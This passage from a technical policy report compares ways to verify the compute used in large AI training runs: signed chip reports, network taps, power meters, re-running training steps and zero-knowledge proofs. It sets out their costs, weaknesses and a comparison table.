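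Today's chips have a poor record against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but a hardware flaw may require new chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A faulty tap or meter should be far cheaper to replace, but it also has to be secure.

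Which method is better depends on who is checking whom. An American or European regulator may accept NVIDIA's signature, but a rival state probably would not, however precise the method. Outside methods suit rivals better. Cankaya hopes they can be deployed within weeks or months, but that looks optimistic for training because the necessary taps and exact replay are still unproven.

### Combining outside measurements with signed reports

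The two approaches can make up for each other's limitations. In the example, attestation identifies the 20,000 accelerators, taps count the training steps, and the verifier measures the operations per step on its own machines. Together these give a total without any counter on the operator's GPUs. Power meters show when the accelerators were idle. To hide work, the operator would have to produce consistent false readings across several systems from different suppliers.

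Re-running training steps on similar hardware can also replace the verifier's guess of the chips' efficiency with a measurement. Suppose these tests show that a step should take 11 seconds, but the run averaged 14. Over 370,000 steps, the extra three seconds add up to about 6.2 million chip-hours. Slow software or network problems might explain the difference, but the verifier would know how much chip time the operator had to account for.

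Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that an attested network card could initially replace a physical tap. The card would be easier to deploy but weaker against an attacker who can alter firmware. It may also be too slow, because a BlueField-3 card can hash about 10 gigabytes per second with the required method, while a 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second.

Combining all these methods would slow training substantially. If an operator lost 21% of its training speed to confidential mode and exact repeatability made each step another 8.2% longer, it would train at about 73% of its normal speed. A verifier might therefore use confidential mode only where the operator needs it or the agreement requires it, and rely on outside measurements elsewhere.

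The table shows what each method could contribute to the four claims if it worked as designed.

| Method | Device claim | Joint-run claim | Total | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip reports | Strong | Needs records of connections or keys | Needs a counter | Only for listed chips |
| Network taps | No | Strong between tapped servers | Number of steps | Reveals extra steps and machines on tapped links |
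| Power and other sensors | No | Weak | Rough estimate | Reveals unexplained activity on metered machines |
| Boundary traffic records | No | No | No | Limits results leaving a known site |
| Re-running sampled segments | No | No | Operations per declared step | Only with an independent count of steps or chip time |
| Zero-knowledge proofs with taps | No | Between tapped servers | Strong for dense pre-training | Reveals extra steps and data in the tapped run |
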